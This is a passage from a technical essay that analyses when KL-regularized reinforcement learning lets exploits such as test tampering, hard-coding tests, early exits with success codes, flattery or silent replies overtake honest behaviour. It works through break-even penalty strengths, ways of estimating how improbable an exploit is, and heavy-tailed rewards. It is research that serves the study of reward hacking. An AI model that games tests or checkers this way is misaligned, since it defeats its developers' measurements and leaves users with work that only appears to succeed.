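They exceed 1 when (e − hs) × exp(1/β) is greater than h(1 − s). If e is no larger than hs, the left side is zero or negative, and no value of β can satisfy the inequality. If e is larger than hs, the exploit dominates once

1/β > ln[ h(1 − s) / (e − hs) ]

The condition e > hs requires the reference model to exploit the tests more often than it honestly passes them. The next table evaluates this condition for h = 0.99 and e = 0.01 and lists the break-even β for lumped honest attempts.

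| Success rate of honest attempts | Break-even β, honest attempts lumped | Break-even β, passing attempts separated | Exploit's share as β approaches 0, separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.217 | 0.213 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 0.217 | 0.190 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.215 | 0.109 | 50.3% |
| 2% | 0.213 | none | 34% |
| 5% | 0.207 | none | 17% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the two calculations give nearly the same threshold. At 2%, one gives a threshold of 0.213, while under the other, tampering never overtakes honest behavior. Training on a real problem presumably falls somewhere in between, depending on how easily the model learns to succeed more often.

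In the separated case, the exploit's rarity matters only relative to how often the reference model succeeds honestly. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million can dominate only on problems that the reference model solves less than about once in a million attempts. On a problem that the reference model never solves, any exploit that always passes will dominate at a small enough β. Golechha and colleagues kept only problems that a strong model rarely solved, and so selected for conditions that favor the exploit.

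The result follows because responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as in the reference model at every β, as the two kinds of tampering did earlier. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. In one of their simulations, an option that was 15 times as likely as an equally rewarded alternative before training was still 15 times as likely afterward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another paper by Dymetman, describes how, with 0-or-1 rewards and β approaching zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to the responses that the checker accepts.

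In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) conclude that on any given prompt, exploits make up the same fraction of accepted responses at every β. The tilt makes accepted responses more likely without changing the mix of exploits and honest responses among them. They use this constant fraction as a baseline and find that in actual training the fraction drifts both above and below it.

A KL penalty cannot reduce exploits here without also reducing correct solutions. At a success rate of 5%, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts tampering from 16.8% of responses to 5.4% and working solutions from 83.1% to 26.5%. Both fall by a factor of 3.1, and honest attempts that fail make up the difference. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a broader version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Because the reward depends only on how often the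 checker accepts a response, swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit" among the accepted responses would leave the training record unchanged. No method that relies on that record alone, including regularization toward a reference model, can guarantee fewer exploits without also reducing correct responses. That guarantee requires extra information about which accepted responses are correct.

Exploits can still appear to spread when researchers pool their results over many prompts. Suppose the coding model tampers 1% of the time on each of two problems. Its honest attempts pass half the time on the easy problem and one time in a thousand on the hard one. Under the reference model, nearly all accepted responses come from the easy problem, and 3.9% of the pooled total are exploits. As β approaches zero, every response on both problems is accepted, so the hard problem contributes half of them,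 and 91% of its accepted responses are exploits. The pooled share of exploits rises to 46%, even though the mix of accepted responses has not changed on either problem. Li and colleagues found this kind of drift in their own environment, where pure filtering raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points, so they report averages of the per-prompt fractions.

All of this depends on the rewards being exactly equal, and many training rewards add small terms for things like length or formatting. Suppose that honest attempts pass 5% of the time, so that no threshold exists when rewards are equal, and that a length penalty lowers the reward of a working solution to 0.98 while a short piece of tampering still earns 1. Working solutions are 4.95 times as common as tampering under the reference model, so L between the two is only 1.6 nats, and the break-even β is 0.02/1.6, or 0.0125. At β = 0.001,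 which GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the same 0.02 difference would make tampering about 100 million times as likely as a working solution.

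## How improbable an exploit is under the reference model

Developers choose β and can read the rewards from the training record. The log-improbability L is harder to obtain. The running example assumes that the reference model tampers with the tests 1% of the time, but a real exploit may be so rare that nobody has seen the reference model produce it.

### One response or the whole class

The probability of one exact response is easy to compute, but it falls steeply with length. Suppose a tampering response is 200 tokens long, including the model's reasoning, and its tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5. The whole response has a log-probability of −100, which is a probability of about one in 2.7 × 10⁴³. A response twice as long, with the same average, has a log-probability of −200.

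The threshold compares the total probability of all exploit responses with that of all honest responses, so neither number belongs in it. If all wordings of the exploit together make up 1% of the reference model's responses, the break-even β for a reward advantage of 1 is 0.218, whereas using the probability of the single response would give 0.010. A developer who relied on the lower figure would think a β of 0.05 was more than enough to prevent tampering, but the optimal policy at that β tampers almost every time.

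Comparing one exploit with one honest response is no better, because that mostly measures length. If the honest solution had 1,000 tokens with the same average, L would be −400, and tampering would seem to dominate even without a reward advantage.

It is rarely possible to add up the probabilities of all the wordings exactly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) did this for a small model, DistilGPT2, in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They limited its output to two tokens and defined a bad output as one containing a word from a fixed list, which took about 50,000 evaluations. At ten tokens, a model with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

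In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice when they measured how readily prompts extract instructions for making dangerous substances. In most of their experiments they used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They note that this measure leaves out the same instructions with the words in another order, which are just as dangerous. To cover all the wordings, they had to sample at least 100 responses per prompt and search each one for a telltale keyword.

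### The chain rule for KL divergence

Class probabilities also set a minimum on the KL divergence. Write c for the class that contains the response y. The probability of y is the probability of its class times its probability within the class, and this holds for both policies. The log-ratio therefore splits into two parts, and averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL over responses = KL over classes + average over classes of the KL within each class

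The average weights each class by how often the trained policy uses it. KL divergence is never negative, so the KL over responses is at least the KL over classes.

The divergence of 4.6 nats calculated earlier for constant tampering applies when the policy keeps the reference model's mixture of tampering responses. If the policy uses only a template that accounts for one in 10,000 of those responses, the divergence rises by 9.2 nats to 13.8. If it repeats the 200-token response word for word, the divergence is 100 nats. The tilted optimum has none of this extra divergence when all the tampering earns the same reward, because it leaves the mixture unchanged.

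If training produces a policy that always exploits and diverges from the reference model by K nats, the same inequality implies that the exploit's probability under the reference model is at least e⁻ᴷ, so L is at most K.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, applied the tilt to classes of responses. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, chose which of eight safety tests to run next or which of twelve steps to take in a physics problem. They grouped responses by the choice made and estimated the reference probabilities from 4,096 samples per starting point. Over eight rounds of training, the formula's predicted changes in probability correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 and 0.89. This fit required treating β as about three times its nominal value, which means the models moved less than the formula predicts at the nominal β. The probabilities of eight or twelve options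 are also much easier to estimate by sampling than the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit.

### What changes L

L depends on both the prompt and the reference model, and rewording the prompt can change it a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often safety-trained chat models comply with harmful requests. They used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply was 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst rewording. This lowered L from 26 nats to 6.5, which would raise the break-even β from 0.038 to 0.154 for an exploit with a reward advantage of 1.

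That example is the worst of 25 rewordings, and the smaller figure is uncertain because the direct check of the method used only 10,000 samples per request. The requests were for harmful answers rather than exploits, but it would be surprising if exploits were much less sensitive to wording.

Mentioning the loophole in the prompt should also affect L. To tamper, the coding model has to notice that it can edit the tests, choose to do so and make the edit correctly. Suppose the probabilities are 1/50, 1/10 and 1/2, each given the steps before it, so their product is 1/1,000 and L is 6.9. A prompt that points out that the tests are editable makes noticing nearly certain and lowers L to about 3.0. If the prompt also forbids editing them, the model may become less likely to choose to do so, and L could rise or fall overall.

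Fine-tuning data can change L before reinforcement learning begins. If one demonstration in a thousand tampers with the tests, a model that matches its data tampers at the same rate, and L is 6.9 regardless of its earlier value. But removing every such demonstration doesn't guarantee a large L. Imitation training minimizes KL(data ‖ model), which averages over the data. If the data contain no tampering and the model tampers 1% of the time, the tampering adds only 0.01 nats per response to the training loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to tamper less.

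Each step of the exploit that the model might fail to take adds to L, so five steps with a probability of 1/10 each give 11.5 nats. If the later steps follow almost automatically once the model has begun, nearly all of the improbability lies in the first step. A longer task can lower L by giving the model more chances to begin. With a one-in-a-thousand chance at each of 100 points, the model starts the exploit in 9.5% of runs, and if it always finishes, L is about 2.4 nats.

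### An argument that simple exploits stay affordable

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a reference model trained to imitate trustworthy people may give a reward-maximizing exploit a fairly high probability even if those people would never attempt it. Their argument concerns an idealized reference model that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. Each hypothesis gets a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

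In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor cannot be sure what the people it predicts would do, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures the policy's distance from the predictor, not from the people. A policy that always takes an action to which the predictor gives 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from people who never take that action.

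The other two premises concern simplicity. A policy that nearly maximizes reward has a short description, roughly "search for whatever scores highest", even if its actions are elaborate. And a predictor that favors short programs is especially unlikely to assign a very low probability to simple behavior in a situation absent from its data.

The theorem makes this precise. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first occurrence of some easily described circumstance. Take any program in the predictor's collection and modify it so that it behaves as before until E occurs and maximizes reward afterward. If the modification adds B bits, the new program has at least 2⁻ᴮ times the prior weight of the old one. Up to the moment E occurs, both programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data can have separated them. Doing this for every program shows that at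 least a fraction 2⁻ᴮ of the predictor's total weight is on "after E, maximize reward". The KL divergence of the reward-maximizing policy from the predictor is therefore less than B bits, or 0.69 × B nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, but the proof implies multiplying by it when the divergence is in nats.)

B is the sum of the lengths of the shortest programs for the reward function, E and a number that encodes the target reward, plus a constant. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. B doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after E, so if rewards accumulate over a long run, the exploit's reward advantage grows while the bound on its KL divergence from the reference model stays the same.

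More training data does little to make an exploit less probable under the reference model. As the data grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe. But the paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also imitate the predictor until a suitable event occurs, adding almost no KL divergence while it waits.

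Whether the bound counts as small depends on β. If B were 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of program, the bound would be 693 nats. For a single episode with a reward advantage of 1, that guarantees that the exploit dominates only when β is below about 0.0014. Coefficients that low are in use, but the theorem alone would not rule out that a β of 0.01 is enough to prevent the exploit from dominating.

### Silence as an exploit

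Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained only to predict text. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation of 256 tokens, and Mixtral itself played the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a small classifier. They capped the policy's total KL divergence over the conversation at 10 or 20 nats instead of penalizing it.

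With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once the transcript showed two people exchanging blank lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the policy did this only part of the time. They trained four policies at this budget and discarded one that earned much less reward. When they lengthened the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20.

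GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a rarity of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behavior than from the model trained to imitate humans.

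If a policy shows a behavior in every conversation and its KL divergence from the reference model is 20 nats, then by the chain rule the behavior has a reference probability of at least one in 485 million. Sampling from the reference model would probably never have turned up a behavior at that lower bound, but with a reward advantage of 1, an exploit with an L of 20 nats overtakes honest behavior once β is below 0.05.

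### Do real reference models resemble the predictor?

The experiment supports the claims that regularizing to an imitator still allows simple, unhuman behavior and that reinforcement learning can find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test whether maximizing reward is simple, since silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns. Blank lines are also about the easiest pattern for a text predictor to continue, so the KL divergence may not be as low for an exploit in which every step is different.

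The theorem applies to an algorithm that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues defend the algorithm as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, which better systems might come to resemble. Mixtral's training and the ideal predictor both minimize the divergence from the data to the model. But even if a B-bit program could produce a behavior, a finite network may give that behavior a probability below 2⁻ᴮ. "Search for whatever scores highest" is a short instruction, but it raises the probability of an elaborate exploit only if the reference model can carry out the search. This suggests that the argument should apply better to stronger reference models. It also applies better to crude exploits, such as exiting early with a success code, which need hardly any search.

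In a later stage of training, the reference model has often also been fine-tuned for helpfulness and safety, so it is no longer a pure predictor. Such training seems to make bad behavior rare without eliminating it. Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%, so on most requests none of the 10,000 samples complied. Training data already contains harmful text, so these results support the premise about leftover probability more than the one about simplicity. The differences between the models are a reason to measure L rather than derive it from a general argument.

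### What a clean sample shows

The simplest way to estimate an exploit's probability p is to draw N responses from the reference model and count the exploits. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 20 is about 3. So if N samples contain no exploit, 3/N is a 95% upper bound on p, and ln(N/3) is approximately a lower bound on L.

| Samples with no exploit | Upper bound on its probability | Lower bound on L | Upper bound on break-even β, for Δ = 1 |
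|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 8.1 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 12.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 19.6 | 0.051 |

A billion samples from one prompt with no exploit among them would show that a β of 0.06 keeps the exploit from dominating, but wouldn't show the same for 0.05. Each tenfold increase in samples raises the bound on the exploit's improbability by only 2.3 nats. Showing the same at β = 0.01 would take about 8 × 10⁴³ samples, so for the small coefficients in common use, direct sampling can reveal that an exploit would dominate but can't rule it out.

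However, L doesn't require a precise probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that reliably estimating a probability near 10⁻⁵ takes about a million samples. A sample that size would yield around ten exploits and a typical error of 30%, which changes L by about 0.3 nats out of 11.5.

### Importance sampling and extrapolation

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of rarer behavior with fewer samples than direct sampling. Researchers build an altered model that produces the behavior more often and draw responses from it. They weight each response that shows the behavior by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and give every other response a weight of zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the behavior's probability under the original model. Angell and colleagues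 altered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model's weights toward the rare event while penalizing its divergence from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For GPT-2 and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates typically fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability. This is an error of at most about 2.8 nats on an L of at least 16, which is accurate enough to be useful for estimating the threshold.

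The serious risk is that the altered model finds only some of the ways to exploit. Suppose tampering has a probability of 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from overwriting the tests, and the altered model has learned only a trick with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The estimate of L will usually come out near 13.8 instead of the true 9.2. With Δ = 1, a developer would put the break-even β at 0.072 and consider 0.09 safe, when the true break-even is 0.109. Yang and colleagues warn that the samples may not reveal that routes are missing. Long responses make the problem worse, because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, and small mismatches multiply.

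Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without having to find an example of it. They fed random inputs to transformers of one to four layers and measured how often a given token scored highest. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then gave each method 65,536 runs. One family of methods fitted a distribution to the network's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail. It did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling, for which they used the same exponential tilt that defines the optimal policy.

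Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Overestimating the exploit's probability is safer when choosing β because it leads to a stronger penalty. An estimate of zero makes L infinite, which suggests that any penalty, however small, would be enough.

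These experiments were done in settings very different from those of coding agents. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens and varied the input, whereas L is measured over varying responses to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues used single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering. Measuring L also requires a person or program to recognize the exploit. If an automated judge wrongly flags one honest response in 10,000, the measured probability cannot fall much below 10⁻⁴, and every rarer exploit will appear to have an L of about 9.

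### Forecasting across many prompts

Training uses many prompts and usually one β, so the prompt with the smallest L matters most when the rewards are similar. To forecast this kind of extreme, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a bad output for each prompt in a small set, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extended it to larger sets. Under this fit, the negative log of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. For rare behavior, the smallest L therefore shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts.

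If the smallest L were 20 nats among 100 prompts and 16 among 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 10.2. With a reward advantage of 1, the β needed to keep the exploit from dominating on any prompt would rise from 0.05 for the 100 prompts to 0.098 for the 100,000. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten (2.3 nats) of the true worst case. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact output, but a smaller test that counted any response containing a keyword also gave accurate forecasts. The method assumes that both sets of prompts come from the same source, so a new batch of training problems with a different loophole would need its own measurements.

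## How sharp the threshold is

Estimates of L are often wrong by a nat or more, so it matters how quickly the exploit's share changes near the dominance threshold. When every exploit earns one fixed reward and every honest attempt another, the log-odds of the exploit in the tilted optimum are Δ/β − L. Converting log-odds to a probability gives

exploit's share = 1 / (1 + exp(L − Δ/β))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at the threshold. A share of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20 and a share of 90% to +2.20, so Δ/β has to rise by 4.39 to take the exploit from 10% to 90%, whatever the value of L. Since the threshold lies at Δ/β = L, this range is narrower relative to the threshold when L is larger. The table shows the resulting range of β for a reward advantage of 1.

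| Exploit's reference probability | L in nats | β for a 10% share | β for a 50% share | β for a 90% share | Highest β divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.218 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 1.4 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 1.05 |

When β is 10% below its break-even value (a threshold ratio x of 0.9), the exploit makes up 63% of responses in the first row, 82% in the second and 99.998% in the third.

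Predicting which side of a sharp threshold a model will fall on takes more precise inputs. At L = 100, misjudging the reward advantage by 5% shifts the log-odds by 5, which is more than the width of the whole crossover. At L = 16, an error of 2.8 nats in L changes the predicted share from 50% to 6% or 94%.

For a fixed β, the crossover spans a reward range of 4.39 × β, which is 0.44 at β = 0.1 and 0.0044 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

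The curve stops being logistic when some honest attempts pass and the policy can single them out. If 0.1% of honest attempts pass and tampering has a reference probability of 1%, tampering reaches 10% at β = 0.42, as before, but reaches 90% only at β = 0.11, because its share levels off at 91%.

### The analogy with a phase transition

The switch from honest behavior to the exploit resembles the freezing of water, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. Ice has lower energy than liquid water, but the liquid has far more possible arrangements of its molecules. The exploit corresponds to ice because it has a high reward and few ways to occur, and honest behavior corresponds to the liquid. The melting temperature is the energy needed to melt the ice divided by the entropy gained, where entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements. The break-even β has the same form, Δ/L.

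Mueller, Janke and Johnston (2013), in *Non-Standard Finite-Size Scaling at First-Order Phase Transitions*, use a simple two-phase model that makes the correspondence exact. It ignores fluctuations within each phase and counts only how much time a system spends in an ordered phase and in the disordered one. Near the transition, the logarithm of the ratio of those times is

ln q + volume × energy gap per unit volume × (inverse temperature − its transition value)

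where q is the number of equivalent ordered phases. An exploit's log-odds are also linear in 1/β. Written with the threshold ratio, they equal L × (1/x − 1), so L takes the place of the volume: at a given percentage distance from the threshold, the log-odds grow in proportion to L.

The ln q term also has a counterpart. If q exploits are equally likely and equally rewarded, their combined L is ln q lower than the L of any one of them, or 6.9 nats lower for a thousand exploits. Mueller and colleagues studied a lattice model in which q grows exponentially with the lattice's length. Extrapolating without allowing for this growth gave two estimates of the same transition temperature that differed by about 30 error bars.

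A true jump occurs only in an infinite system. *Finite-Size Effects and Critical Behavior of the Deconfinement Phase Transition* explains that in a finite volume, the transition spreads over a temperature range inversely proportional to the volume. Similarly, the exploit's crossover has a relative width of about 4.39/L. Any exploit the reference model can produce has a finite L, so its share changes smoothly with β. Calling this a phase transition is a fair approximation at L = 100 but overstates the sharpness at L = 4.6.

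The analogy is also weaker because the threshold can move as L grows. A larger block of ice melts at the same temperature as a smaller one because the energy needed to melt it and the entropy it gains increase in the same proportion. With a 0-or-1 reward, the reward advantage Δ can't exceed 1 however large L becomes, so rarer exploits have sharper thresholds, but at values of β ever closer to zero. A sharp jump at a fixed β requires Δ to grow in proportion to L, as it might for an agent that collects rewards over a long run.

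Physical systems can also get stuck. In the largest lattice that Mueller and colleagues simulated, some states between the two phases were more than 60 orders of magnitude less probable than the common ones, so an ordinary simulation would have stayed trapped in one phase. The tilted optimum describes only the final balance between honest behavior and the exploit, so a sharp threshold in β does not imply that the exploit will take over suddenly during training.

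Song and Zhu apply the physics directly to training, which they treat as slow cooling with β as the temperature. They assign each of the agent's options a height, estimated from how the agent moves between options. Their "order parameter" is the correlation between the difference in height between two options and the log ratio of moves in one direction to moves in the other. Their theory predicts that it rises smoothly as β falls, and they measured a smooth rise. In Gemma-4-E4B, for example, it went from 0.10 to 0.51 over eight rounds of training.

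These experiments had little chance of showing a sharp threshold. The agent had only four or seven options at each step, and if the reference model had given them equal probability, L would have been below 2 nats. The order parameter also does not measure which option dominates. When the researchers added rewards for particular moves, the parameter's final value fell from 0.78 to 0.46 even though training still raised the average reward.

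Their reward measurements are more relevant here. At small β, the theory predicts that average reward falls short of its maximum by an amount proportional to exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the best option and the next best. The upper end of the logistic curve has the same form. For one starting point they examined closely, the measurements at small β fitted this prediction with one free constant. They had also rescaled β to match the training runs, so the fit supports the shape of the curve more than the position of the threshold.

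### Averaging over prompts

A training run covers many prompts, and each has its own Δ and L. Suppose three coding problems come up equally often. Tampering has a reference probability of 1% on problem A, one in 10,000 on B and one in a million on C. Its reward advantage is 1 on A and B, but only 0.5 on C, where honest attempts score higher than they do on the other two.

| β | Tampering on A | Tampering on B | Tampering on C | Average |
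|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% | under 0.01% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% | 0.01% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 67% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The average exploit probability rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.27 to 0.034, a factor of eight. For any single problem, the same rise takes a factor of at most 2.8. The average also levels off near 67%, after the policy has switched to the exploit on problems A and B and before it has begun to switch on C.

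Averaged over many prompts, the steps merge into a smooth curve, and the average exploit share at a given β is roughly the fraction of prompts whose break-even value is above β. For example, if Δ is 1 everywhere and L varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 4 nats, the average rises from 10% to 90% over about 11 units of 1/β, compared with 4.39 for a single prompt. A gradual rise in the overall exploit rate as β falls is therefore not evidence that individual prompts have gradual thresholds.

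### Exploits that come in degrees

Exploits can vary in degree, although we have so far treated them as either present or absent. An answer can flatter the user a little or a lot, and a program can special-case one test or all of them. If the rewards of the reference model's responses form a continuum, there may be no threshold.

Suppose those rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying its density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives

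exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ² + r/β) ∝ exp(−(r − μ − σ²/β)²/2σ²)

When rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve with variance σ², rewards under the optimal policy follow the same curve with its mean shifted up by σ²/β. Halving β doubles the shift, whatever value β starts at, and one kind of response never suddenly replaces another.

The KL divergence of the shifted distribution is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in average reward is σ × √(2 × KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no policy can gain more at the same KL divergence if the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ².

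An arbitrary cutoff can create the appearance of a threshold. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, suppose an auditor counts every response with a reward above 4 as an exploit. These responses have an L of 10.4, and their average reward is about 4.2 higher than that of the rest, so the two-class formula gives a break-even β of 0.41. But they make up only 6% of the tilted optimum at that β, and reach half only when β falls to 0.25. The formula fails because responses just below the cutoff gain almost as much from the tilt as those just above it.

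A reward is often the sum of real quality and error. If the two are independent and both normal, the tilt raises the mean of each by its variance divided by β. When quality has a standard deviation of 2 and error has one of 1, four-fifths of the gain in mean reward comes from real quality, at any β.

This reassuring result depends on the reward staying normal very far from its mean. If the reward were normal with a variance of 1, the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for some tasks would give an optimal policy whose mean reward is ten standard deviations above the reference mean and whose KL divergence from the reference is 50 nats. Only about one reference response in 10²³ would score that high, so we can't check by sampling whether the reward distribution still looks normal there.

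### Rewards with heavy tails

The optimum's behavior at small β therefore depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, classify tails by a number θ. In the simplest case, the probability of a reward above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). Normal distributions have θ = 2, exponential distributions have θ = 1, and a θ below 1 means a heavy tail.

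Responses with a reward near t can be treated as an exploit with a reward advantage of about t and a log-improbability of about t^θ. Its break-even β is therefore about t^(1−θ). With θ = 2, this is 1/t, so more extreme exploits need a weaker penalty before they dominate. With θ = 1/2, it is √t, so the break-even β is 10 for an exploit with a reward of 100 and 100 for one with a reward of 10,000. In this second case, whatever β the developers choose, sufficiently extreme exploits have a higher break-even value.

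In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the probability of exceeding t multiplied by exp(at) goes to infinity as t grows. In other words, the negative log of that probability grows more slowly than t. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and there is no tilted optimum.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen positive amount. The construction raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, without changing their relative proportions. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the negative log of those responses' original total probability, which shrinks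 to zero as t grows.

Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³. It then gets a reward above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that gets such rewards in 1% of its responses raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gets rewards above a million in one response in 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

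The result for reward distributions also applies to language models because a response's reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can reweight responses by reward alone, and by the chain rule its KL divergence from the base policy then equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

Kwa and colleagues write the training reward as true utility plus error. If the utility is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero has nearly the reference model's utility, even when heavy-tailed error makes its training reward enormous. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without the exploit overtaking honest behavior. In the last example, the policy acts like the reference model 99,999 times in 100,000.

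Other policies also score well, and Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too.

Guarantees are better when the reward is light-tailed, because a limit on the KL divergence then also limits the average reward. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the utility of the tilted optimum goes to infinity as β approaches zero. This result holds only if the optimum exists. Exponential tails count as light, but Z is infinite for them once β is small enough, so the optimum no longer exists.

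If the error depends on utility, selecting for ever higher totals of utility plus error can leave utility bounded even when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normal, and the error is also normal when utility lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, yet selection doesn't push utility toward infinity. (They give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because a high total is easiest to reach from the top of that interval. Utility stays bounded either way.) They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experimenters see utility fall when they optimize against reward models whose tails look light.

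### Measured tails and bounded rewards

A language model with a finite context window can write only finitely many responses, so its reward distribution cannot strictly have a heavy tail. It can still look heavy-tailed up to very large rewards, and that is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the Pythia model's scores were approximately normal on random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were heavy-tailed.

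Since samples rarely reach the far tail, they also used a gradient-guided search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. Keeping only the best-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses would produce the same KL divergence and, they say, a far larger gain.

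This is reasonable evidence that these two models are light-tailed on ordinary text. It doesn't rule out better strings that the search missed, and it concerns the whole reward rather than the error. Rewards tied to real-world outcomes may also behave differently. Kwa and colleagues point to financial returns, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

One experiment tested how training responds to an artificial heavy tail. It treated a reward model's score as true utility, added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared, and trained Pythia 1B while adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote sensible text with somewhat too many uses of "the". Later it filled its responses with the word, and its reward passed a billion. This exploit was easy to see, whereas the policies from the proof almost always behave like the reference model.

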